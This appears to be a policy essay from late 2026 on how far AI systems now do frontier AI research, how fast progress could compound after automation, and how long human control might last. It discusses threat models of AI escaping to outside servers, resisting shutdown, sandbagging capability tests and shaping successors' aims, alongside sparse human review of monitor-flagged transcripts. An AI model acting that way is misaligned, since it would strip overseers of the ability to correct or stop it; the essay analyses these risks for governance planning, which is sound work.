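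Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, gives Anthropic's monthly figures for the share of work that Claude leads:

| March 2026 | April | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 12% | 14% | 22% | 26% |

In August, more than 90% of the work was at "AI collaborates" or higher, and none of it was fully automated. A year earlier, most of it had been at "AI assists".

Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with its employees'. They matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time, while two employees rating the same task matched exactly only 35% of the time. The levels are evidently hard to tell apart even for people who do the work, and an error of one level can move a task from "AI collaborates" to "AI leads". The rise since March is therefore more reliable than the 26% figure, because if Claude rated tasks too high in August, it probably did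 so in March too.

Epoch AI has also published its best guesses of how automated 62 tasks are at frontier companies generally. It thinks AI already takes the lead in writing and reviewing code, generating training data, and launching training runs. It puts choosing what to work on, allocating computing power, and deciding what to release still at level 1.

OpenAI's figure, three days of agents' work for every day its researchers work, is a share of time and doesn't show who directed the agents. Google DeepMind's October figures are closer to Anthropic's index. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The other 12% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 26%, which covers more than code and includes work that a person has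 to approve.

### More code than progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). A likely reason is that a release also requires people to decide what to build, check that the parts work together, and agree that it is ready. Anthropic has run into the same limit. Human review has become a bottleneck there, and staff produce more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

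Some of the extra code also goes into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Without AI, though, the company would probably have left the errors unfixed, so the fixes were useful but did not bring the next model four years closer.

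METR researcher Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to Anthropic's figure of eight times as much code. If each line of code is as good and as concise as before, all the models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions, and the estimate would be lower if agents write wordier code than people do.

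### How much faster researchers work

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

METR had also criticised Anthropic's earlier use of such evidence. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate research in key fields, and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. It based this partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. In May, METR replied that the survey revealed little about the risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer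 as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of research accelerating greatly before it was fully automated.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because its own later evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research alone, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

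Experiments would give better evidence than surveys, but they are becoming harder to run. Some participants have to work without AI, and METR (2026) reported in February that many more developers were refusing to take part for that reason. If the people who benefit most from AI refuse, the experiment will underestimate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it could not reliably measure the time of developers who ran several agents at once. METR (2026) still uses surveys because they are cheap and can address questions it could not otherwise study, though people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately.

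METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on November 30, 2026, compared two AI models so that no one had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is in addition to any help Opus 4.6 already provided. But the pilot used a single task with a clear score, which is the kind of task AI does best.

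### Whether progress has doubled at Anthropic

In the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research considerably but had less than doubled its pace. Readers could not tell how close the speedup was to a factor of 2. The private version was less definite, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

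Standard tests are becoming less useful for such judgements. In February, Anthropic hoped to develop new ways of assessing research ability because models were approaching the top scores on existing tests. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are increasingly hard to measure.

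METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. They were at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

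The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, a 1.9-fold acceleration (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. If Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, some of its later gain was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If the competitors had tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests, 1.4 is too low. METR could not rule out either explanation.

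The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise unchanged. The estimate reached 1.9 only after METR added newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic's published estimates had been at least 1.5 in late September and then about 1.7.

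The pace of AI progress can double without automation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90% to April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering). AI was doing little of the research then. METR's baseline period starts in March 2024, so the more recent doubling comes on top of most of that increase.

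METR's very uncertain guess is that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) attributes some of the recent speed-up to progress becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

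This affects the research speed-up, which compares progress with and without AI rather than this year with last year. If the pace of progress doubles and AI accounts for 80% of the growth in its logarithm, AI multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Applying the same 80% to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4. Anthropic could therefore be making progress twice as fast as before even if AI alone had less than doubled the pace.

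Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the estimate, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the estimate depends heavily on METR's judgement. However, METR had far better access than anyone else outside the company.

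### What a doubling requires of researchers

If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. In the company's own example, doubling the pace raises the yearly gain from ninefold to 81-fold. If computing power still only triples each year, efficiency has to improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which would normally take three years of research.

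Research also needs computing power to test ideas, so overall progress speeds up less than researchers do. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes for simplicity that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model the pace of research rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra estimates that researchers at first had to become 4 to 9 times as fast to double overall progress, and perhaps 10 times as fast by now, because the easiest ideas have gone. If AI itself multiplies overall progress by 1.7 instead of 2, the same arithmetic means researchers must be about six times as fast.

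A tenfold speed-up here means each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times the staff. Anthropic's employees informally report an approximately twelvefold speed-up from the company's internal models, so Cotra's estimate is consistent with METR's finding. These reports are weak support because they rely on the kind of self-estimate that METR distrusts.

Anthropic once estimated, when its staff were reporting a speed-up of about four, that doubling overall progress would take a much larger one of roughly 40. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this and guessed that a speed-up of five would be enough. If a doubling does need a speed-up of 40, employees working 12 times as fast cannot explain METR's result, and much of the acceleration must have some other cause.

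### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. According to Decrypt, the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the code. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

AI may be contributing even if the pace is steady, by offsetting a slowdown. But the October figures are hard to reconcile with the view that every leading developer is already accelerating the way Anthropic seems to be.

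Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior figure at the company, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was using the term for AI that helps to build its successors, which is a much weaker claim than AI building them alone. The situation may have changed since October, or the company's index may have been too coarse to show the contribution he called "major". The measured trend is better evidence than his remark, though the remark is more recent.

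### What would happen without the researchers

No company has run a removal test on its whole research staff, but there is evidence about how well AI does parts of the work they would leave behind. AI needs little help when the goal is fixed. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

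AI is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

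These cases favoured the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision could have been better. In a control set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every decision belonged to one of these two groups, a model that won 64% of the first and 20% of the second would need more than about two thirds of the decisions to be in the first group to beat the researcher overall. This estimate is rough, since some of the suggestions that did not win may have been just as good as the researcher's, but it suggests that in April the model was more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement.

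METR's November tests included two tasks that depend heavily on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a task that companies need done, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

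In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 placed the model "well below" the company's researchers and engineers. In October, METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic mainly by helping people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers spoke of "signs of life".

If AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, as estimated, losing it would slow the company by about 41%, to 59% of its current pace. To reach parity, AI working alone would have to exceed that 59%. To pass Cotra's 25% test, it would have to reach 75% of the current pace, nearly 1.3 times what the staff could manage without AI. A system that can't choose good research directions is unlikely to come close to either threshold.

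### Which versions of the definition hold

By early December 2026, some readings of "AI does most frontier AI research" were true, others were false, and a few could not be settled with the available evidence.

| Version of the definition | Status |
|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code | Met at Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| AI puts in most of the working time | Met at OpenAI, by its own count |
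| AI at least collaborates on most of the work | Met at Anthropic |
| AI leads most of the work | Unmet at Anthropic in August (26%) |
| AI does most of the work with no human involvement | Unmet at Anthropic in August (0%) |
| Progress is twice as fast as before | Probably met at Anthropic, unmet at Google DeepMind in October |
| AI alone has doubled the pace | Undecidable at Anthropic (central estimate 1.7) |
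| AI could make some progress with no people | Undecidable without a removal test |
| AI alone would progress faster than people alone | Almost certainly unmet |
| Progress would slow by less than 25% without people | Almost certainly unmet |

Anthropic's policy threshold is closest to the row for progress twice as fast as before, so meeting it doesn't mean that AI leads most of the company's research, let alone that the company could do without its researchers. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by early November, when it said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic decided later that month that it had met it.

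The version in which AI leads most of the work is the most relevant to the argument about oversight. At that level, people no longer take part in most tasks and only approve the results. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal research platform. Automated monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reached a human reviewer.

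The 26% figure is also more than three months old. Between March and August the share rose an average of five percentage points a month. At that rate it would be about 46% in December and would pass half in January 2027. This straight-line projection may mislead, because the remaining tasks include the decisions that AI handles worst. A different extrapolation that Mowshowitz quotes has Claude leading Anthropic's research only by the middle of 2027. Neither date would apply to the whole industry, because a company with Google DeepMind's October figures could still be some way behind.

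## How long control would last after automation

If people lost control of AI a week after it took over most frontier AI research, the automation and escape definitions would put the end of the warning window at almost the same date, but if control lasted ten years, the dates would be ten years apart. How long control lasts depends on how fast AI improves once it does the research, how much it has to improve before people can no longer stop it, and whether anyone slows it down. Forecasters have worked hard to estimate the speed, but they know very little about how much improvement it would take.

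When research moves faster, more happens in a given number of months, so a government also has less time to respond to each development. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the discoveries and crises of the last century packed into a decade. In their scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose a response. People would think no faster than before, so it would be like living through the century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers might help, but many institutions have fixed timetables. The US drug regulator, for example, must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead.

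### The software feedback loop

If AI fully automates AI research while the supply of chips stays fixed, AI can still improve through better software, which includes training methods, data and model designs. Better software lets the same chips do more research, and that research improves the software again. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether this loop would speed up or slow down. Each improvement adds to the research workforce, but researchers find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work.

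In the simplest example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. In theory, an infinite number of doublings would then fit into eight months. The threshold between slowing down and speeding up is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the last.

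The full model replaces papers with a number *r*, which is unrelated to the preparation time in *T* − *r*. Here *r* is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input (all the research so far) doubles. A doubling of software is any improvement that helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

For software to double, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. The AI workforce has also doubled in the meantime, so the time each doubling takes changes by a factor of

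2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*).

At *r* = 1.2 this factor is about 0.89, so each doubling is 11% shorter than the last. If the first takes three months, the infinite series of doublings would take 3/(1 − 0.89), or about 27 months. In practice, progress would slow as the software approached the limit of what the chips can do. At *r* = 0.7 each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, so progress gradually slows.

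The table shows how long five or ten doublings would take if the first took three months.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Five doublings (32-fold) | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% longer | 7.8 years | 256 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 2.5 years | 13 years |
| 1 | The same | 15 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 12 months | 19 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 8 months | 10 months |

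If people would lose control after ten doublings, they could have less than a year or more than a lifetime, depending on *r*, but *r* hardly matters if they would lose control after one or two. The model can't show how many doublings it would take, because it measures how much research AI can do, not how well AI could resist being switched off.

A company might also take a while to discover which row applies. In the first year, software would double about three times at *r* = 0.7 and five times at *r* = 1.2, and a company with imprecise measurements could confuse the two. The difference would be obvious in the second year, when software would double fewer than two more times at *r* = 0.7 and about 13 more times at *r* = 1.2.

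The first doubling might take less than three months. Eth and Davidson use one month as an illustration, which would divide every time in the table by three. Even at *r* = 0.7, software would then improve about 30-fold in the first year, which they consider roughly similar to the present yearly gain from software, chips and spending combined. Progress could therefore continue at roughly today's pace for a year, starting from AI that could already do all the research, even if each doubling took longer than the last.

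### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers can estimate *r* before automation by comparing the growth of human research with the improvement in software. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured research by the number of people publishing in the field and got a central estimate of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best use of limited resources), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

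These figures leave out some of the ways AI improves. Eth and Davidson think that using a model better after its main training could raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and that new abilities, as opposed to greater efficiency, might double it again. Their best guess is that *r* is currently between 1 and 4. Because the historical gains came while researchers had more computing power every year, they reduce the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed supply of chips. These are the top and bottom rows of the table. They put the chance of accelerating progress in that world at 30% to 60%.

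The historical evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the loop would speed up. The adjustments are mostly judgement, and they are about as large as the differences between the estimates. Image recognition systems also differ from general AI systems, and Epoch AI measured the cost of training models, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running them.

*r* will also fall as software approaches the limit of what a given set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson doubt that the first fully automated researchers will be close to that limit. By rough estimates, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to 10^26. If AI could learn as efficiently as a person, training would take about a hundredth of the computation, which is between six and seven doublings of efficiency. The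 comparison depends on a very uncertain figure for the brain, but it suggests there is room for several of the doublings in the table.

### Chips and training runs

The main argument for a longer interval is that automated AI researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips. They learn what works by running experiments, and a company that gained a million researchers would have no more computers than before. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that Anthropic's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up its progress. He says full automation might only double the pace of research, or might raise it 10- or 20-fold.

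Wiblin also describes a researcher who could now do in an afternoon some of the doctoral work that took a year a decade ago. Better tools have done little more than keep progress steady since then, because the problems became harder. This is one person's recollection about some tasks, but it shows that a huge gain in productivity can have a small effect on the overall pace.

Suppose scarce chips limit the pace of research so that it rises only with the square root of labour, as in Cotra's estimate for Anthropic. A hundredfold increase in AI researchers then makes research ten times as fast. Doubling software raises the pace of research by a factor of only √2, so the feedback loop speeds up only if *r* is above 2, rather than 1. Eth and Davidson's original range of 1 to 4 includes values on both sides of this higher threshold.

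However, better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method trains the same model with half the computing power, the company can run twice as many experiments of that size. In the simple case, this would move the tipping point back towards 1. AI researchers could get more from each experiment by finding mistakes before it starts and stopping it as soon as the result is clear. They might also need fewer large experiments, because small ones can predict some of the results. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

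The reply works only if small experiments remain informative. Anthropic's agents found an alignment method that worked on small models but made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the one they want to build, experiments will need more computing power as frontier models grow, and greater efficiency won't let researchers run more of them. A fixed supply of chips would also remove a source of easy discoveries, since some algorithms become useful only when computing power reaches a new scale.

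A real company would get new chips during the interval, which would shorten it. Wiblin estimates that the world's available computing power triples every year. The fixed-chip model leaves out this growth to isolate the effect of software.

New models also take time to train. An idea may have to wait months for the next training run before it improves the AI that does the research. If the first run took two months and each later run took 10% less time than the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 25% less, they would fit into eight months. But a company would have to use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs. With a 30-fold gain, for instance, it could make a run a third as long and have a tenfold gain left for a better model.

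Davidson estimated that training time would make the interval one to three times as long. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, added training runs to its forecasting model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this made the predicted progress after automation somewhat slower. They also suspect the model is missing other delays of this kind.

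### Tasks that stay with people

If AI does most of the research but not all of it, the tasks that people still do would limit the overall pace, by Amdahl's law. Wiblin expects these to be messy tasks, where nobody can quickly tell whether a decision was right. He describes a café in Stockholm where an AI agent manages two human baristas. The agent handled the Swedish paperwork but ordered 120 eggs that the café couldn't cook. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. On a test that imitates a month of office work, the best model fully completed about 3% of the tasks.

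A café is a poor model of an AI company because much of an AI company's work can be scored clearly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that when results are easy to check, AI can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as METR's standard test suggests. But someone also has to decide which research to pursue over the next year, and feedback on that decision arrives slowly, as it does in a café.

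In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues that AI may not need much creativity to improve itself. He thinks most progress in AI comes from making a system larger, seeing what breaks, and fixing it. Ideas that change the field, such as the transformer design behind current language models, are rare. An uncreative AI could therefore continue the research by itself, although Clark accepts that it would be slower than one with original ideas. His argument is a good reason to expect automation soon, but a weaker reason to expect control to end very soon afterwards.

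A company can also move its people to the work that AI does badly. If AI does 95% of the tasks, the same staff can spend 20 times as much effort on the remaining 5%. Eth and Davidson expect this to make research much faster even before full automation. It would help less with tasks such as setting the company's direction, since 20 people can't make one decision 20 times as fast.

The tasks left to people also give them a chance to intervene. A company whose staff still choose every major training run can refuse to start the next one. If AI takes over those decisions last, people will lose their best opportunity to slow the research just as it is about to become fastest.

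### Forecasts

Published forecasts of automation use different milestones. Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, uses adequacy, parity and supremacy. Clark asks when a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without people. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecast from November 10, uses a "superhuman AI researcher". A company reaches this milestone when it would rather have AI researchers and no people than the world's best human researchers and no AI. This is stricter than parity, which compares AI with the people the company actually has.

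Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also forecasts parity. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of his post, gives his date and Cotra's.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Adequacy in AI research | Within a couple of years |
| Cotra | Parity in AI research | Early 2030 |
| Cotra | Supremacy in AI research | Within a year of parity |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI research | Early 2031 (median) |
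| Clark | A frontier model trains its successor alone | 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's forecast is the most recent and gives the earliest date. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the group's forecasters moved their dates after METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The new forecast is therefore only as reliable as that assessment, which METR considers very uncertain.

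Fewer people have forecast the interval itself. Cotra thinks supremacy would follow within a year of parity, because she expects research to speed up massively once AI companies in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. Greenblatt's median dates for parity and for AI that outperforms top experts at almost all mental work are about a year and a half apart.

The AI Futures Project has also compared its members' assumptions about the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence. With Kokotajlo's assumptions, it takes one year. It takes 1.75 years if the only change is to use Eli Lifland's estimate of how quickly AI gets better at "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments. Kokotajlo set this number at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1, which he raised to 2.3 in August. Since coding is automated before research, the time from research automation to superintelligence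 would be shorter in each case.

An older calculation gives a similar answer. In *AI 2027*, AI went from automating coding to superintelligence in one year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the same change would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

These estimates are not independent, because the forecasters read each other's work and several of the figures come from one model. They also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. People could lose control before superintelligence if a less capable system escaped, or they might keep control of a superintelligence if they had solved the alignment problem. For planning, a year or so is a reasonable central guess for the interval, though a few months or several years are also plausible. In most of these cases, a legislature that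 needs two years to pass a law would have to begin before automation.

### Lengthening the interval

Companies usually test an AI most carefully before they release it to the public. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that testing at that point is too late if the AI is already doing research inside the company. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a misaligned AI automates research in late 2027 and builds a successor with its own aims. By December, company and government leaders are deferring to that successor. A test before public release could not undo the first AI's influence. The essay recommends slowing development and internal use as well as release, and argues that it would be better for companies to release such models before using them for AI research.

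AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* turns this into a rule. Companies would have to wait a set time, perhaps nine months, after training a model before using it for AI research. They could still sell their newest models. The public would then see a model before it helped build the next one, and the developer would have time to look for misalignment.

The delay would matter more as progress sped up. If software doubled every three months, a nine-month-old model would be three doublings behind the newest one, so the company would be doing research with software one eighth as good. If software doubled every month, the gap would be nine doublings, or about 500-fold. The rule would also limit how quickly one generation could follow another. If each model had to wait nine months before helping to train its successor, at least three years would pass between the end of the first model's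 training and the end of the fifth's. In the example with *r* = 1.2, all the doublings took only 27 months.

To enforce the rule, auditors would have to find out which model did each piece of work, when it finished training, and whether the work was AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this, but the boundaries would cause arguments. A company might keep making small updates to an old model and claim it finished training long ago. It might also want exceptions for safety research, which often resembles capability research.

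Another of the group's proposals would limit how companies use their computing power. They might have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. They would have to publish the safety research, so a company that secretly used that share to improve its models would be giving the results to its competitors. Auditors would need to confirm that the customers were real and that the company wasn't training new models on the answers it sold, which is easier than judging the purpose of every experiment. However, the group expects a fixed share to slow progress mostly while models are less capable, when a delay is less valuable.

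Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes letting companies train very large models as long as the models cannot do AI research. Inspectors from an international project would test each model at regular intervals during training, and some might work inside the companies. Runs this large are so expensive that only a handful of companies would need inspecting. Testing whether a model can do AI research is difficult, because the model could deliberately do badly or a company could train it to, and general skill at coding and mathematics might turn into research ability with a little extra training.

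The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer a limit on the risk itself. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum. In the group's illustration, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating coding to outperforming top experts at almost all mental work, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Risk limits might reduce that chance to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China, which would average roughly 1% a month for each of three leading companies.

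A company could move faster when it had good evidence of safety, and it would have a reason to withdraw a model it caught trying to shape its successor's aims. But the assessors would have to recognise misalignment and predict what the next training run might produce, which is much harder than checking how a company uses its chips. The group also expects companies to press for favourable estimates and warns that a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

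A pause would require less judgement about what each model can do, but more certainty that everyone had stopped. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and could prove it. It thinks a company pausing alone would mostly change who was in the lead. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes.

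The inspectors would have to detect secret training runs, which Anthropic considers far easier to hide than missile silos. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and a company or country that continued in secret could take the lead. Anthropic cites the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement, but adds that such verification systems took decades to build. If AI is likely to automate its own research in 2027, there isn't time to spend decades building one for AI.

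In July, the AI Futures Project proposed a much longer delay, with a verified slowdown between the United States and China that would put off superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. Kokotajlo would have companies reveal everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check their work. This would make secret research harder, but companies and governments would have to give up secrets they now regard as a competitive advantage.

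A slowdown in the United States alone would give less time. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind. If American progress stopped, the group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up, longer than the current gap, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models. It thinks a year could still be enough to reduce the risk substantially if companies used it well. The group wants strict limits to begin by the time AI can fully automate coding, and its members disagree about whether the limits should begin now.

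The group thinks the US government could order a simple version of the pause with almost no preparation, by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Inspectors would only have to check that no chips were training new models. The companies would keep earning money, and the government could use the pause to set up rules that allowed some research to continue.

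## Where the two definitions give different answers

If AI had taken over most frontier AI research but no system had escaped, a pause that a government can order with almost no preparation would still help, but a law that takes two years to pass might not. How much the choice of definition matters therefore depends on which of the two events has happened and what people plan to do about it.

### Four cases

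Suppose an AI has copied itself to outside servers and nobody can remove it, but people still do most frontier AI research. The point of no return has passed under the escape definition but not under the automation definition. If the AI is weak, the escape definition is wrong. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that some systems able to copy themselves and resist shutdown might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm. People could live with such an AI, as they already do with old computer viruses that nobody has eradicated, and still prevent anyone from building a more dangerous one. But if the escaped AI is already dangerous, the automation definition is wrong, and a government that relied on it would keep preparing for a deadline that had already passed.

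If AI does most of the research but every copy stays on its developer's machines, the point of no return has passed under the automation definition but not under the escape definition. The automation definition is wrong if the developer has kept the research to a pace its staff can follow, or would notice a serious flaw and stop. But if the staff are approving models they no longer understand, and one of those models has aims that nobody will discover until it can resist correction, the escape definition is wrong.

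Once both events have happened, the window has closed under either definition, but the closing dates may differ. In the recorded talk *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, Lermen suggests that people might have only days or weeks to act once AI begins improving itself rapidly. The two dates would then be so close that the choice between them would hardly matter. Both definitions could also be wrong. If a weak AI escaped from one company while another company automated its own AI research under close supervision, people could still prevent a disaster.

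If AI has neither escaped nor automated research, both definitions count the window as open, which can also be wrong. In two of Kokotajlo's examples, politics closes the window before either event happens. Barnett adds that it could also close if AI chips spread to so many places that no government could find them all, or if a war between the United States and China made an agreement between them impossible.

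### Interventions after automation and after escape

As with the falling ball, the deadline depends on the means of stopping the danger.

| Intervention | Does it work after automation? | Does it work after escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the work | Only for a small sample | No, except on copies the developer still holds |
| Retraining a model | Yes, if people can find the flaw and the model can't resist | No, except on copies the developer still holds |
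| Switching it off | Yes, if people know when to and are willing | No, by definition |
| A national rule | Depends on what the rule requires | Only against the next dangerous system |
| An international halt | Yes, but it is much harder to verify | Only against the next dangerous system |

Automation most weakens people's ability to read the research, because they can read only so much. Their ability to retrain a model lasts longer, because a company that knows what is wrong with a model can retrain it without following all the research behind it.

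Whether automating AI research makes a national rule harder to comply with depends on what the rule requires. If it requires qualified staff to understand each important experiment, companies may be unable to comply once AI does most of the experiments, unless they slow down. If it only requires companies to be able to cut the power to their models, automation makes little difference.

An international halt might have to come even earlier than automation. Barnett describes an agreement that would ban training runs above a certain size, move AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that made smaller training runs more dangerous. Inspectors could enforce the research restrictions by tracking and regularly interviewing the fairly small number of people who can advance the field, but this would achieve much less if AI could do the research.

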